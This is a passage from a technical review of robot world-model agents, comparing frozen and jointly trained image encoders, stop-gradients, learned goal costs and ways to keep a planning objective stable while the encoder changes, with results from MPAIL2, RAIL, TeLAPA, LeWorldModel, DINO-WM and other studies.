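The robot learned to pick up and place the block in under 40 minutes. It also learned to retry missed grasps, whereas the imitation policy often carried on with an empty gripper. But the researchers used success labels to choose the best checkpoint afterwards. Someone without such labels couldn't know when to stop training and might get performance closer to the last checkpoint's. In a harder version of block pushing, with only an external camera, MPAIL2's best checkpoint reached 63% and imitation reached 26%.

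Two of the other agents in the study had encoders that learned from the value loss alone. One, DAC, inferred its reward as MPAIL2 does. The other, RLPD, received recorded actions and rewards that were either hand-designed or based on human labels. Neither succeeded in any of the real-robot evaluations. When the researchers gave DAC a predictor and trained its encoder on latent prediction instead, its best checkpoints succeeded 64%, 16% and 4% of the time on the three tasks in the table. That change also altered how the policy trained, so the improvement may not come entirely from the encoder. Still, the result suggests that the value loss alone is not enough to train an encoder on less than an hour or so of images. It isn't evidence against combining the value loss with latent prediction, as TD-MPC2 does.

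MPAIL2's reward-free latents contained enough information to predict the learned reward a few steps ahead. On held-out real block-pushing episodes, the error in the reward predicted one step ahead was 7% of the reward's spread within an episode. At seven steps, the planner's full horizon, the error was 43%. The latents did not collapse, although they had only about a dozen effective dimensions out of 512.

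### Letting the gradients into MPAIL2

Han and colleagues then directly tested letting reward and value losses also train MPAIL2's encoder. They trained the altered agent on simulated block pushing from images, five times from different random starting points. At every update they rescaled the additional gradients to the size of the latent-prediction gradient, so that neither could dominate.

In four of the five runs, the latents of the demonstrations shrank to nearly a single point for part of training, which never happened to the original agent. While they were collapsed, the reward head could no longer distinguish the demonstrations from the robot's own recordings, so it gave the robot nothing to learn from. The three runs that stayed collapsed longest barely succeeded. The average number of successes over all of training fell from 244 to 100.

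The failure is surprising because the reward loss is low when the two kinds of recording are easy to tell apart, and collapse makes them impossible to tell apart. The value loss might be responsible, or the reward and the encoder might have destabilised each other by changing together. The experiment let both losses reach the encoder at once, so it can't distinguish between these explanations.

It isn't a test of TD-MPC2 either. TD-MPC2 learns from rewards that the environment supplies. It also normalises its latents differently, by dividing each one into groups and converting the numbers in each group into positive numbers that sum to one. Hansen and colleagues call this step essential to stable training, and MPAIL2 doesn't use it.

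So the experiment is good evidence against training an encoder on a reward that is still being learned from demonstrations, at least without further safeguards. It is much weaker evidence against using a reward that measures something fixed. For an agent with one task and a reliable reward, TD-MPC2's approach seems the better starting point, because the reward can make the encoder keep details that training on prediction alone would drop. The argument for a stop-gradient is stronger when the reward is uncertain or the owner expects to change the task.

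### Reusing MPAIL2's encoder

The researchers also changed the task. They trained the robot to push or place a block in one direction, then gave it demonstrations of the opposite direction and continued training from its existing weights.

| New task | From scratch, best / last | Transferred, best / last |
|---|---|---|
| Push the other way | 88% / 80% | 90% / 64% |
| Pick up and place the other way | 53% / 43% | 94% / 47% |

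Transfer mostly saved time in pushing, where the robot reached its best checkpoint after 20 minutes instead of 50. In picking and placing, it also made the best checkpoint much better. Most of the gains had disappeared by the last checkpoint, and in pushing the transferred agent was then worse than the one trained from scratch.

Carrying over only the encoder and predictor, with a new reward head, value networks and policy, worked about as well as carrying over everything, which supports the claim that the reusable knowledge is in the world model. But the same kind of encoder transferred badly in an agent that acted from its policy without planning. The agent's best checkpoint on the new pushing task reached 14%, compared with 53% when the agent learned from scratch. A planner can search for new actions as soon as the reward head changes, while a policy trained for the old direction has to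 unlearn its old behavior. The researchers did not test how well an encoder trained on reward would transfer, so the experiment doesn't show that keeping reward out of the encoder's training was necessary.

### A reward that is still being learned

Han and colleagues also measured something close to objective drift. They scored a fixed set of transitions with the reward from each saved checkpoint, then computed one minus the rank correlation between checkpoints 25 training iterations apart. A result of zero means the two checkpoints ranked every transition in the same order. The ranking changed quickly early in training and then settled.

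These changes can't all count as objective drift, because the reward head was relearning its weights throughout, as the designers intended. The encoder was also changing, and the measurement doesn't separate the two effects. Isolating the encoder's effect would require freezing an old reward head, feeding it latents from later encoders, and checking how its rankings changed.

The experiment does show how a changing reward affects the policy and the planner. While the reward was changing, the policy lagged behind the best plan under the current reward, and it lagged further when the reward changed faster. The planner kept up better because it searches again at every step. After 200 iterations, the simulated robot succeeded 70% of the time with the planner and 36% with the policy alone. By iteration 500, the reward had settled and the order had reversed, with the planner at 34% and the policy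 at 63%. The reward still agreed with the true return as closely as before, so the researchers attribute the reversal to the planner's search.

The reward head's inputs can also matter. In another variant, the head scored a latent and an action instead of two successive latents. The robot succeeded just as often, but late in training this reward ranked its episodes no better than chance. The reward's correlation with true return was 0.00, compared with 0.27 for the original. Once the robot moved much like the demonstrator, its actions no longer distinguished successful attempts from the others.

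A check of a learned reward against the real task should also include an untrained reward for comparison. In real block pushing, MPAIL2's reward was strongly correlated with how close the cube ended up to the goal. But 20 reward heads with random weights had correlations of similar size, some positive and some negative, because almost any function of the image reflects where the cube is. Training reliably gave the correlation the right sign, but the MPAIL2 paper warns that the correlation's size alone is not evidence that the reward tracks progress.

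### Separate training in Simulus

*Simulus* (Cohen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) separates the parts more completely, training the encoder, the world model (here, the predictor with its reward head) and the controller on separate losses. For images, the encoder trains with a decoder to reconstruct the picture, and it turns each image into 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 512. The predictor learns to forecast the next tokens and the reward, but its errors don't change the encoder. The controller learns only from futures the predictor generates.

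Cohen and colleagues argue that this gives each part a simpler loss and keeps the losses from interfering with each other. Engineers can also develop or replace one part without redesigning the rest. However, neither reward nor predictability then influences what the encoder keeps. Hansen and colleagues avoid reconstruction for a related reason. An agent doesn't necessarily need a faithful picture of the scene to control it.

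Simulus learned from limited experience better than other world-model agents that don't plan, on three sets of tasks. It uses a learned image encoder on only one of them, a set of Atari games. On the other two, fixed rules turn numbers and symbols into tokens, so those results aren't evidence about which gradients should reach an encoder. The Atari agent's encoder keeps training after the predictor and controller have started training, and both must adjust as the tokens' meanings change.

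### Success and failure as an input

A model can also receive information about success without a reward loss. *Direct Experience World-Model Optimization* (Zhan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) includes the label "success" or "failure" in the model's input and trains the model to predict the video that follows. The researchers look for moments where an attempt could still have gone either way and collect a successful and a failed continuation from each. Both kinds of continuation train the video predictions, but only the successful ones train the robot's choice of actions.

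On two simulated tasks for a robot hand, training on successful actions alone gave success rates of 86.7% for watering a plant and 72.0% for folding glasses. Adding video of the successes raised them to 88.7% and 74.0%, and adding video of the failures raised them to 90.7% and 77.3%. With 150 trials per task, a two-point gain is only three trials, so the individual steps are weak evidence. Prediction error on held-out video fell more clearly, by 32.7% and 17.8% relative to training on actions alone.

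A value head estimates progress towards success from the model's video representations. The robot uses this estimate only to decide when to steer its actions towards those the model associates with success, and it starts steering when the estimate stops rising. This rule produced the success rates of 90.7% and 77.3% above, compared with 86.7% and 73.3% without steering and 78.0% and 52.0% with constant steering. Even in this limited role, a value head that no longer matched the representations could substantially lower success by switching the steering on at the wrong times.

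## Letting the encoder change while holding the goal in place

Several designs fall between freezing the encoder and training it without restriction. They were mostly designed to improve performance, so the experiments tend to measure task success rather than whether a goal stayed the same.

| Design | What stays fixed | What it prevents | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze the early layers | Early visual features | Losing those features | The last layer can rotate, rescale or drop them |
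| Train the encoder slowly | Nothing | Sudden changes | The same drift, later |
| Penalise changed scores on reference scenes | The scores of those scenes | Drift on those scenes | Drift elsewhere |
| Describe latents by reference examples | The reference images | Rotation, uniform rescaling | Uneven rescaling, lost distinctions |
| Re-encode stored goals | The goal images | Rotation, outdated goal latents | Uneven rescaling, lost distinctions |
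| Refit the head | Labelled images | Rotation, rescaling | Lost distinctions, situations without labels |

Learning the objective on top of a frozen encoder is a different approach, which comes last.

### Freezing some layers, or slowing all of them

Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning Through Adaptively Pretrained Visual Encoder*, freeze the first three layers of a pretrained encoder and continue training the last. They first pretrain a ResNet-18 on ordinary photographs to give similar latents to two altered copies of the same photograph and different latents to different photographs. As pretraining proceeds, they make more use of the kinds of alteration that the network handles worst. The network then becomes the encoder of DreamerV3, an agent that learns to act from futures its world model predicts. The encoder's last layer trains with the world model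 to reconstruct images and to predict latents, rewards and whether the episode continues.

Training on a narrow task therefore can't erase the features in the early layers. But the last layer determines which of them reach the objective. It could rotate the latent, swap the weights of the block and the lamp, or drop the block. If the four layers are ResNet-18's usual four stages, the last one holds about three-quarters of the network's weights. Zhang and colleagues nevertheless call the encoder "fixed" when they list their contributions.

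On a simulated walking task, they compared this encoder with two that had the same architecture but started from random weights, one fully trainable and the other trainable only in its last layer. The world model's observation loss fell faster with the pretrained encoder. This is evidence that pretraining helps, but it doesn't show what freezing three of the layers contributed.

Another option is to train the whole encoder, but slowly. *JEDI* (Lim, Shah and colleagues, 2026) sets the encoder's learning rate to 0.3 times the predictor's. The predictor is a diffusion model, which produces the next latent by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. Both the predictor's error and the error in predicting reward train the encoder. The paper uses the slower rate and a stop-gradient on the target latent to reduce collapse, and doesn't present them as a way to keep a goal stable.

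Slowing the encoder mainly gives the other parts more time to adjust. At 0.3 times the speed, an encoder that moves steadily in one direction needs about 3.3 times as many steps to cover the same distance. If noise moves it at random, the distance grows with the square root of the number of steps, so it needs about 11 times as many. A reward head that keeps training, like JEDI's, can catch up in that time, but a fixed head will eventually become just as wrong as it would with a faster encoder.

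JEDI also keeps each number in the latent between −3 and 3. This stops training from stretching a feature without limit, but training can still shrink a feature to almost nothing.

The ablation on five Atari games favours letting the encoder learn from prediction:

- The full agent did best.
- Performance fell when the predictor learned to output the next latent directly, without the denoising steps.
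- It fell further when the denoising error could no longer reach the encoder.
- An encoder trained separately to compress and reconstruct images did worst.

These results concern how the encoder learns, and they don't show that a rate of 0.3 is better than 1. A separately trained image compressor is also probably weaker than a general-purpose encoder such as DINOv2, so the last result is only weak evidence about freezing a good encoder.

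### Penalising changes in a module's output

Changes to an encoder matter to a downstream module only if they change what the module computes. Mammadov, Zuidberg Dos Martires and Stork (2026) use this fact in *RAIL* to stabilise a policy. They train a "teacher" that sees more than the "student" that will eventually perform the task. In TunnelVision, one of their test tasks, an agent crosses a grid of obstacles. The teacher sees all nine cells around the agent, and the student sees only the three in front. Two encoders map both views of a situation to nearly the same latent, so a policy trained on the teacher's latents also works on the student's.

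Each round of training has two phases. First the policy stays fixed while the encoders train. Then the encoders stay fixed while the policy learns from reward, with no gradient reaching the encoders. At the start of the first phase the program saves a frozen copy of the encoders, and it penalises any later change in the policy's output. For a single encoder, with $\pi$ for the policy and $\cos$ for the cosine of the angle between two output vectors, the penalty is

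$$L_{\text{stability}}=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\cos\big(\pi(E_{\text{old}}(o_i)),\;\pi(E(o_i))\big)$$

The latent itself may move as far as it likes, provided that the policy's output keeps its direction.

Without the penalty, the student's success in TunnelVision fell from 100% to 53%, and the teacher's from 100% to 55%, though the five runs without the penalty varied widely. The teacher and student declined together, so the penalty seems to help the policy learn on a changing encoder more than it helps the student copy the teacher. The benefit depends heavily on the task. In QuarterCheetah, a simulated running task, the student's score fell from 2,510 to 2,343. Success barely changed in the other two tasks, staying at 100% in one and falling from 98% to 95% in the other.

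RAIL needs its stop-gradient as well. In a task where only the teacher receives the location of the target corner, the student succeeded every time with it, by searching. When the policy's loss also trained the encoders, the teacher still succeeded every time, but the student's success rate fell to 28% because the encoders had begun to pass on information that the student would never have.

### Applying the penalty to an objective

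The same idea could protect an objective head. This is an inference from RAIL, which anchors only a policy. Let $E_0$ be the encoder with which the designer tested the head $C$, and let $o_1,\dots,o_N$ be reference scenes. While the encoder trains, its loss would include

$$L_{\text{anchor}}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(C(E(o_i))-C(E_0(o_i))\big)^2$$

The squared difference replaces RAIL's cosine because a score is a single number, and the cosine between two positive numbers is always 1. The program has to keep only the images and their original scores, not the old encoder.

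In the earlier rotation example, the head used the first coordinate as the cost. A reference photograph with the block at $(1,0)$ had a score of 1, which the rotation would change to 0, so the penalty would be 1. The encoder could avoid this penalty by keeping the first coordinate the same while still changing the second. With a linear head on 192 numbers, the penalty constrains one direction in the latent space and leaves 191 free for better features, whereas freezing the encoder would fix all 192.

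When the goal is a photograph, the penalty would apply to changes in distances. In the lamp example, retraining raised the cost of putting the block in place but leaving the lamp two units off from 0.04 to 4. Penalizing that change would push the encoder back towards the old balance between the objects. A rotation would incur no penalty because it preserves distances.

This loss sends a gradient through the objective into the encoder. That was dangerous when the encoder was trained to lower the cost, but here it is trained to reproduce a recorded score, so the loss increases if an ordinary scene scores better than it did in the record.

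This approach has three main drawbacks. First, the reference scenes have to cover what matters, because the penalty doesn't directly limit the scores of other scenes, and a planner will search for any plan that scores well. Second, the penalty preserves mistakes. If the old encoder got the block's position wrong in dim light, the new one has to get it wrong too, unless somebody corrects the recorded score. Third, the agent acts on predicted latents, so the predictor has to be updated as the encoder changes, even if every reference score is right.

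The reference scores should also stay fixed across updates. RAIL saves a new copy of its encoders every round, which suits a policy that is supposed to improve, but doing the same for a goal would let the small changes permitted in each round add up.

### Describing a latent by its relation to examples

A head can also avoid depending on the latent's coordinates. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (Maiorca, 2026), a doctoral thesis that builds on joint work published from 2023 onwards, starts with two networks trained separately on the same images. One may represent a Persian cat with 512 numbers and the other with 2,048 completely different ones. Maiorca argues that the relations between images are much more similar across networks than the numbers are, and uses those relations to connect modules from different networks without retraining.

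One method, *relative representations*, picks a set of reference images $a_1,\dots,a_m$ and describes every new image by its angles to them:

$$r(o)=\big(\cos(E(o),E(a_1)),\;\dots,\;\cos(E(o),E(a_m))\big)$$

The scoring head would read $r(o)$ instead of $E(o)$. After each encoder update, the program would re-encode the reference images. If training has rotated all the latents or scaled them all by the same factor, the angles between them are unchanged, so the fixed head gives the same scores.

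The method fails under uneven rescaling. If a reference image has both the block and the lamp one unit out of place, and a new image has only the block one unit out, the cosine between them is 0.995 under the old encoder of the lamp example but about 0.10 under the new one. A head that relied on this cosine would produce very different outputs for the same photograph under the two encoders.

Angles also discard the latents' length. The latents $(1,0)$ and $(2,0)$ have the same angle to every reference, so in the two-dimensional example the head couldn't distinguish a block one unit away from a block two units away. This matters less if the encoder already gives all its latents about the same length. Using too few reference images would lose further information.

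The method could help when an owner replaces the encoder entirely, for example by swapping a small DINOv2 for a large DINOv3. With 300 reference images, both encoders would give the head 300 numbers. The numbers would differ, because the two networks' outputs differ by more than a rotation, so the designer would have to test the head again.

Maiorca's thesis also covers direct translation, which uses examples encoded by both networks to build a map from one network's latents to the other's. To keep an objective in place, the map would go from the new encoder's latents to the old encoder's, so that the objective head could be applied to the result unchanged. De Blanc's map from a new ontology to an old one serves the same purpose. Such a map is much easier to find with pairs of latents from the same images, which requires running the old encoder on those images before discarding it.

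### Re-encoding an archive

*Beyond Single-Model Optimization* (Lillo and Cheney, 2026) uses an agent called TeLAPA to show that re-encoding can keep a whole archive up to date, not just a single goal photograph.

TeLAPA learns a sequence of small grid-world tasks, such as finding a key and opening a door. For each task it stores a few hundred policies that solve it in different ways, and an encoder turns recordings of each policy's behaviour into a latent. On a new task, the agent picks stored policies whose latents lie far apart, tries each briefly and continues training from a promising one. Like a stored goal embedding, these latents go out of date when the encoder changes.

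While TeLAPA's encoder learns from a new task, a loss keeps its latents for a set of reference episodes close to those of a frozen copy, in both direction and length. This is stricter than RAIL's penalty because it constrains the whole latent, not just a module's output. After the update, TeLAPA recomputes the latent of every stored policy from its saved episodes and recalculates the scaling it applies to all latents.

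The full agent averaged 70.6% success over 20 runs, compared with 50.7% for a version with a fixed encoder and no re-encoding. It also recovered its performance on old tasks after an average of 3.4 million steps instead of 5.6 million, though both figures are very uncertain. It took 1.3 times as long to run as an agent that kept training one policy, and needed up to 53 gigabytes of memory.

Lillo and Cheney attribute the gain to maintaining the latent space, but a fixed encoder doesn't drift, so its archive never needed re-encoding. The comparison suggests that letting the encoder learn helps as long as the archive is maintained. Measuring the damage that re-encoding prevents would require comparing TeLAPA with a version whose encoder keeps learning while the stored latents go out of date. The latents here also only help the agent find old policies and aren't used as a reward. An error therefore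 wastes some trials, whereas an outdated goal can send a robot to the wrong place.

Re-encoding requires the original recordings, so it isn't possible for an owner who kept only the latents, whether to save space or to protect the privacy of people in the images.

### Refitting the head needs new labels

A trained scoring head has no goal image to re-encode, but its designer can keep the images and ratings used to train it. After each encoder update, the program recomputes the images' latents and fits a new head to the same ratings. This also helps with Byrnes's worry about attaching people's ratings to changing latents, because the ratings stay attached to the images.

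Refitting the head can undo a rotation or rescaling of the encoder's output in the situations that the ratings cover. Suppose the old encoder gives $(x,y)$ for the block's position and the cost is $x+y$. If the encoder gives $(-y,x)$ after training, the correct new head subtracts the first coordinate from the second to recover $x+y$.

Suppose that the block is on the line $y=0$ in every stored photograph. The new latents then all have the form $(0,x)$, and each rating equals $x$. A head that gives the second coordinate a weight of 1 fits every rating exactly, whatever weight it gives the first. Standard training methods often keep weights small, so the first coordinate would probably get a weight of zero. The refitted head would then ignore $y$, which is half of the goal, and give a block at $(0,1)$ a cost of 0 instead of 1. This would happen even though the encoder has lost no information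 and the head has no error on its data.

One more rated photograph, with the block somewhere off that line, would fix this. In practice, it is harder to know which photographs are missing. A linear head on 192 numbers needs at least 192 suitably varied examples to determine its weights, and a more flexible head usually needs many more.

New situations make this worse, and they are often why somebody retrained the encoder. Suppose a robot moves to a house with glassware, and its encoder learns to represent how close a glass is to the edge of a table. None of the old photographs contains a glass, so the head can't learn whether that distance matters by being refitted on them. People also have to rate scenes from the new house.

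The designer can get ratings more easily from the old encoder with its old head, which can score any number of new images. But these ratings only copy the old objective, including any mistakes it makes about glassware. This method works best in familiar scenes, where new ratings are least needed.

### Learning the goal cost over fixed features

In the remaining designs, the objective is learned. In *Learning Latent Goal Costs for Visual World-Model Planning with an Expanding Curriculum*, the encoder is I-JEPA, a pretrained network that is kept frozen, and the predictor is frozen after training. In one test environment, DotWall, a ball has to pass through a doorway to reach a goal in another room. When the ball is just across the wall from the goal, it looks almost as if it has reached it, so plain latent distance gives that position a low cost even though the route is long.

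A small network, the *adapter*, sits between the latents and the distance. It changes the predicted latent and the goal's latent before the planner compares them. The predictor still receives the original latents. At first the adapter changes nothing, and the planner starts near the goal, where plain distance works fairly well. Whenever a run succeeds, the adapter learns that later images on the route should generally have a smaller distance to the goal than earlier ones. The starting positions then move further out. Failed runs help too, because the program ranks their images by how close they came to a successful route.

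| Environment | Plain latent distance | With adapter |
|---|---|---|
| DotWall, all cases | 54% | 98% |
| DotWall, goal in the other room | 24% | 96% |
| PointMaze, all cases | 82% | 96% |

Both versions used the same encoder, predictor, planner settings and 50 test cases in each environment, so the improvement comes from the cost function. The improvement also held in rooms with the wall and doorway moved, where the adapted cost function identified the position with the shorter route in 85.8% of comparisons, compared with 71.9% for plain distance.

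For DotWall, the agent needed 6,121 practice runs, a signal for success, and a way to start at chosen distances from the goal. The researchers warn that covering the starting positions would become resource-intensive with more than two coordinates. A robot arm has more than two, even without counting the objects around it.

The effective objective changed as the adapter learned, even though the encoder was frozen. In DotWall, the adapter trained in 24 rounds, and each round could change how the agent ranked the same images. The designers intended these changes, but an auditor who checked the cost after round 10 would have to check it again after round 24. The adapter also affected some of its own training signal, because it determined which failed runs seemed close to success. An early error could therefore affect later training.

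Yu and Ye (2026), in *Time-to-Goal*, train a similar cost without extra practice runs, on top of a frozen LeWorldModel. The only part that trains is a network $f$ with about 180,000 weights, plus a scale $\alpha$:

$$d(z_a,z_b)=\alpha\,\|f(z_a)-f(z_b)\|$$

From each recording the program draws a starting latent $z$, a later one and a still later one. With a margin $m$, the loss is

$$\max\big(0,\;m+d(z,z_{\text{near}})-d(z,z_{\text{far}})\big)$$

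The loss is zero once the later image is at least $m$ further from the start than the earlier one. Nobody has to supply rewards or label which runs succeeded.

Yu and Ye explain why plain distance is not enough on its own. States far from the goal tend to have latents about equally distant from the goal's latent, whether they are 90 or 95 steps away. In a four-room environment, plain distance picked the closer of two such states 50.3% of the time, which is about chance, while the learned cost picked it 61.5% of the time. They also tried summing a plan's cost over either the last one or two predicted states or all of them.

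| Task | Plain distance | Learned cost, last states | Learned cost, all states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant in a maze | 18.0% | 58.7% | 48.3% |
| Moving a cube | 32.0% | 63.3% | 4.0% |
| Four rooms | 40.7% | 78.7% | 81.3% |
| Push-T | 40.0% | 51.3% | 42.0% |

The average rose from 32.7% to 63.0%. On the cube task, the learned cost also used a shorter planning horizon than plain distance did, so the difference on that task may not come from the cost alone. Excluding the task barely changes the averages, which become 32.9% and 62.9%.

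The 4.0% shows how much a small choice about the objective can matter, since the encoder, predictor and learned distance were the same in both columns. The gripper has to approach and grasp the cube before moving it, and those states may still count as far from the goal. A planner penalized for every such state can choose a plan that skips the grasp.

### Training the encoder with its cost

The distance in *Time-to-Goal* is the same in both directions, but knocking a cup off a table takes much less time than putting it back. Bai and Xiong (2026), in *Temporal-Distance-JEPA*, add a term that depends on the direction:

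$$d(z_s,z_g)=\|f(z_s)-f(z_g)\|+\max_k\,\max\big(0,\;h_k(z_s)-h_k(z_g)\big)$$

Here $f$ and $h$ are small trainable networks, $z_s$ is the current latent and $z_g$ is the goal latent. For two images from the same recording, training fits the cost to the number of steps between them. For images from different recordings, a loss pushes the cost above a minimum, on the rough assumption that one image can't be reached quickly from the other.

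Unlike the two previous designs, this one doesn't freeze the encoder. The encoder, predictor and cost train together on

$$L=L_{\text{pred}}+0.5\,L_{\text{roll}}+L_{\text{time}}+0.09\,\mathrm{SIGReg}$$

$L_{\text{pred}}$ and SIGReg are LeWorldModel's prediction error and collapse penalty. $L_{\text{roll}}$ is the error when predicting five steps in a row, and $L_{\text{time}}$ trains the cost. The planner can use either this learned cost or plain latent distance.

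| Task | LeWorldModel | New agent, learned cost | New agent, plain distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two rooms | 97.4% | 100.0% | 99.0% |
| Two-joint arm | 96.0% | 97.0% | 95.0% |
| Push-T | 83.6% | 69.0% | 86.0% |
| Moving a cube | 68.0% | Below 82.2% | 82.2% |

The gain on the cube task is large, but the others are small. Each figure comes from ten runs of the same trained network, so they don't show how much the results would vary with retraining.

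On Push-T, the learned cost ordered images by time better than plain distance did, with a rank correlation of 0.91 against 0.79, but it led to worse plans. Bai and Xiong traced nearly all its failures to the period after the robot had touched the block. Of 50 attempts, about 14 failed at that stage, compared with 6 under plain distance. The last few degrees of rotation take little time, so they may barely change a cost based on time. Using the learned cost far from the block and plain distance near it gave a success rate of 77.6%, still below plain distance alone.

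*Time-to-Goal* found the opposite on Push-T, where a learned cost helped. Its start and goal images were 75 steps apart, and planning with plain distance succeeded only 40% of the time, so getting near the goal was probably a larger part of the problem. The two agents also used different planners. A cost that measures time seems most useful when the goal is far away, but placing the block at an exact angle still requires a cost that depends on the angle.

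In an ablation that bears directly on drift, the researchers replaced the directed cost with a symmetric one and retrained the agent on the same time labels. They then planned with plain distance on Push-T, so the planner used neither learned cost. Success still fell from 85.3% to 57.3%. The altered head had affected planning only through the training of the encoder and predictor. If several of an agent's objective heads train a shared encoder, redesigning one could therefore change how well the agent pursues the other objectives, even if nobody has changed those heads.

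## Does freezing the encoder limit what the agent can do?

Freezing the encoder limits an agent if the task needs information that the latents leave out and that further training would have added. To show this, a comparison must find that an agent with a trained encoder succeeds where one with a frozen encoder fails under the same conditions. A low success rate with a frozen encoder isn't enough, because the predictor, the planner or the cost could also be at fault.

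### What a fair test would keep the same

In a fair test, two agents would have the same recordings, predictor, latent size, planner and amount of compute. Both encoders would start from the same weights, and only one would keep training. Most published comparisons instead set a frozen encoder pretrained on a huge image collection against a jointly trained one that starts from random weights, so they change the pretraining as well as the freezing, and the two may have opposite effects.

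No published experiment appears to isolate the effect of freezing the encoder for an agent that plans in latent space. In a 2018 experiment by Amy Zhang and colleagues, a frozen encoder did much better than one trained online, but the two encoders also learned from different data.

Comparisons between frozen encoders come closer to the right standard. *Latent Video Prediction for World Modeling* (2026) tests four of them on Meta-World, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm. Each encoder gets the same planner and the same predictor of about 3.2 million parameters, with no encoder-specific tuning. The researchers replayed a scripted expert through the test program, which succeeded every time, and tried random actions, which never succeeded, so a low score can't come from a broken test. The latents still differ in size because the encoders divide the scene into 196 to 576 patches, and more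 patches mean more computation.

*stable-worldmodel* (2026), a software platform for this kind of research, runs all its world models, including DINO-WM, under the same planner. Each model only has to supply functions that encode images, predict latents and calculate costs. This should make the missing experiment fairly easy to run.

The closest comparison comes from self-driving. *ForeDrive* (2026) trains one driving system in four ways. One version pretrains the world model and then freezes it, another keeps training it but stops the planning loss from reaching the encoder, and two let that loss update the encoder. Letting the planning loss update the encoder raised PDMS, a composite driving score, to between 89.6 and 89.9, even though the predicted latents matched the real ones less well.

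This is some evidence that training helps when a loss directly measures driving quality. But the frozen version freezes the predictor along with the encoder, and the system doesn't search for plans by scoring latents with a separate objective module. The result may not carry over to an agent like DINO-WM, which has no planning loss to train on.

### LeWorldModel against DINO-WM

The best-known comparison of the two designs is in *LeWorldModel*, which tests its jointly trained agent against DINO-WM, whose DINOv2 encoder is frozen. Each agent's settings stayed the same across four simulated tasks.

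| Task | Better planner | Explanation the paper offers |
|---|---|---|
| Push-T | LeWorldModel, 96% to 92% | Its latents capture what the task needs |
| Two-joint arm (Reacher) | LeWorldModel | None |
| Moving a cube (OGBench-Cube) | DINO-WM, slightly | Complex 3D images make an encoder harder to train |
| Two rooms | DINO-WM | SIGReg spreads the latents over far more dimensions than the task has |

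LeWorldModel's four-point lead over DINO-WM on Push-T is small. The success rates are averages over three training runs, each tested on the same 50 cases, so the lead amounts to two cases per run on average. LeWorldModel stayed ahead when DINO-WM also received the robot's own position, an input it did not have in the main comparison.

The explanation for the two rooms is plausible. Only the position of a dot changes during an episode, which takes two numbers to describe, while SIGReg pushes the latents to vary equally in 192 directions. The encoder has to fill the other directions with something, and whatever it uses will affect the distance to the goal.

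The researchers tested what the latents contain by training readouts to recover physical quantities from them. The table shows the correlation between the recovered and true values, first for a linear readout and then for a small neural network.

| Quantity | DINO-WM | LeWorldModel |
|---|---|---|
| Push-T: block position | 0.997 / 0.999 | 0.986 / 0.999 |
| Push-T: block angle | 0.979 / 0.995 | 0.902 / 0.990 |
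| Two rooms: agent position | 0.824 / 0.999 | 0.996 / 1.000 |
| Cube task: cube position | 0.991 / 0.998 | 0.997 / 0.999 |
| Cube task: gripper rotation | 0.828 / 0.917 | 0.124 / 0.213 |
| Cube task: cube rotation | 0.176 / 0.304 | 0.062 / 0.164 |

On Push-T, a linear readout recovers the block's angle better from the frozen encoder, but the agent with the trained encoder plans better. In the two-room task, the readout works better from the trained encoder, but the agent with the frozen encoder plans better. So, as in the earlier comparison with PLDM, missing information probably doesn't explain the differences in success on these two tasks.

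On the cube task, the encoders do differ greatly in how much information they keep, but the difference favours freezing. LeWorldModel's encoder kept very little about the gripper's rotation, while DINOv2 represented it well without training on the task. The paper attributes this to DINOv2's pretraining on about 124 million images. Losing the rotation may not have hurt LeWorldModel much, because the task only requires the cube to reach a position. An owner whose goal photograph showed the gripper at a particular angle would be better off with the frozen encoder.

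### Tokens, model size and speed

LeWorldModel plans up to 48 times faster than DINO-WM and completes a full plan in under a second. The speed comes from the size of the latent rather than from joint training. LeWorldModel represents an image as a single vector of 192 numbers, while DINO-WM uses about 200 vectors, one for each patch, and its predictor processes all of them at every imagined step. PLDM, which also represents an image as one vector, plans about as fast as LeWorldModel.

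A frozen encoder that outputs one vector should be fast too, but those Zhou and colleagues tried did badly on Push-T, with success as low as 20% for a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet. They blamed lost spatial detail. That explanation is incomplete, because in *LeWorldModel* an agent with a jointly trained ResNet-18 encoder succeeded on Push-T 94% of the time, against 96% with its usual encoder.

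The contrast between 20% and 94% is probably the best available evidence that freezing can limit an agent, since the architecture and task are the same and both encoders output one vector. It isn't a clean test, because the predictors and training procedures differ. Still, it suggests that one vector can hold enough detail for Push-T if the encoder learns from images of Push-T. Training an encoder to classify photographs does little to make it record a block's exact angle. DINOv2's patches avoid this problem by keeping nearly all the detail, but they make planning slow.

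The computing budget for planning can also change which agent does better. When both agents had the same budget, LeWorldModel did significantly better than DINO-WM on Push-T and on the cube task, where DINO-WM had been slightly ahead. A robot may therefore do better with a trained encoder when it has a second to decide and with a frozen one when it can wait a minute.

Model size doesn't seem to explain LeWorldModel's results, since its networks are small. But the latent does need to be large enough. Success on Push-T dropped when it had fewer than about 184 dimensions and improved very little above that.

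### A less favourable run for LeWorldModel

In *LaLa-World*, Song, Gu and colleagues (2026) used a different kind of predictor, a small language model whose input includes actions written in words, such as "move 2 left and 4 up". They kept the encoder frozen. For comparison, they trained several other agents, including LeWorldModel and DINO-WM, on the same recordings and tested them with the same planner settings. None of the agents received the robot's body position.

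| Task | LeWorldModel | DINO-WM | Terver and colleagues' agent | LaLa-World |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wall | 24.0% | 90.6% | 79.2% | 95.8% |
| PointMaze | 24.0% | 59.4% | 60.4% | 56.2% |
| Push-T | 59.4% | 65.6% | 68.8% | 81.2% |
| Meta-World, reach | 16.7% | 52.1% | 66.7% | 75.0% |
| Meta-World, reach past a wall | 16.7% | 43.8% | 47.9% | 52.1% |
| Average | 28.1% | 62.3% | 64.6% | 72.1% |

The frozen encoders do better in every row, although the gap between LeWorldModel and DINO-WM on Push-T is within the margin of error. Both agents did much worse on Push-T than in LeWorldModel's own tests. One likely reason is that the robot had to carry out a single plan without a new observation, whereas in LeWorldModel's tests it had time to make a second plan that corrected the first.

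This comparison isn't entirely fair to LeWorldModel. Song and colleagues gave the three agents with frozen encoders the better of two encoders for each task, while LeWorldModel had only one design. LeWorldModel's settings may also suit some of these tasks badly. But Lucas Maes, the first author of LeWorldModel, also co-wrote *LaLa-World*, so the poor results are unlikely to come from carelessly reproducing his agent.

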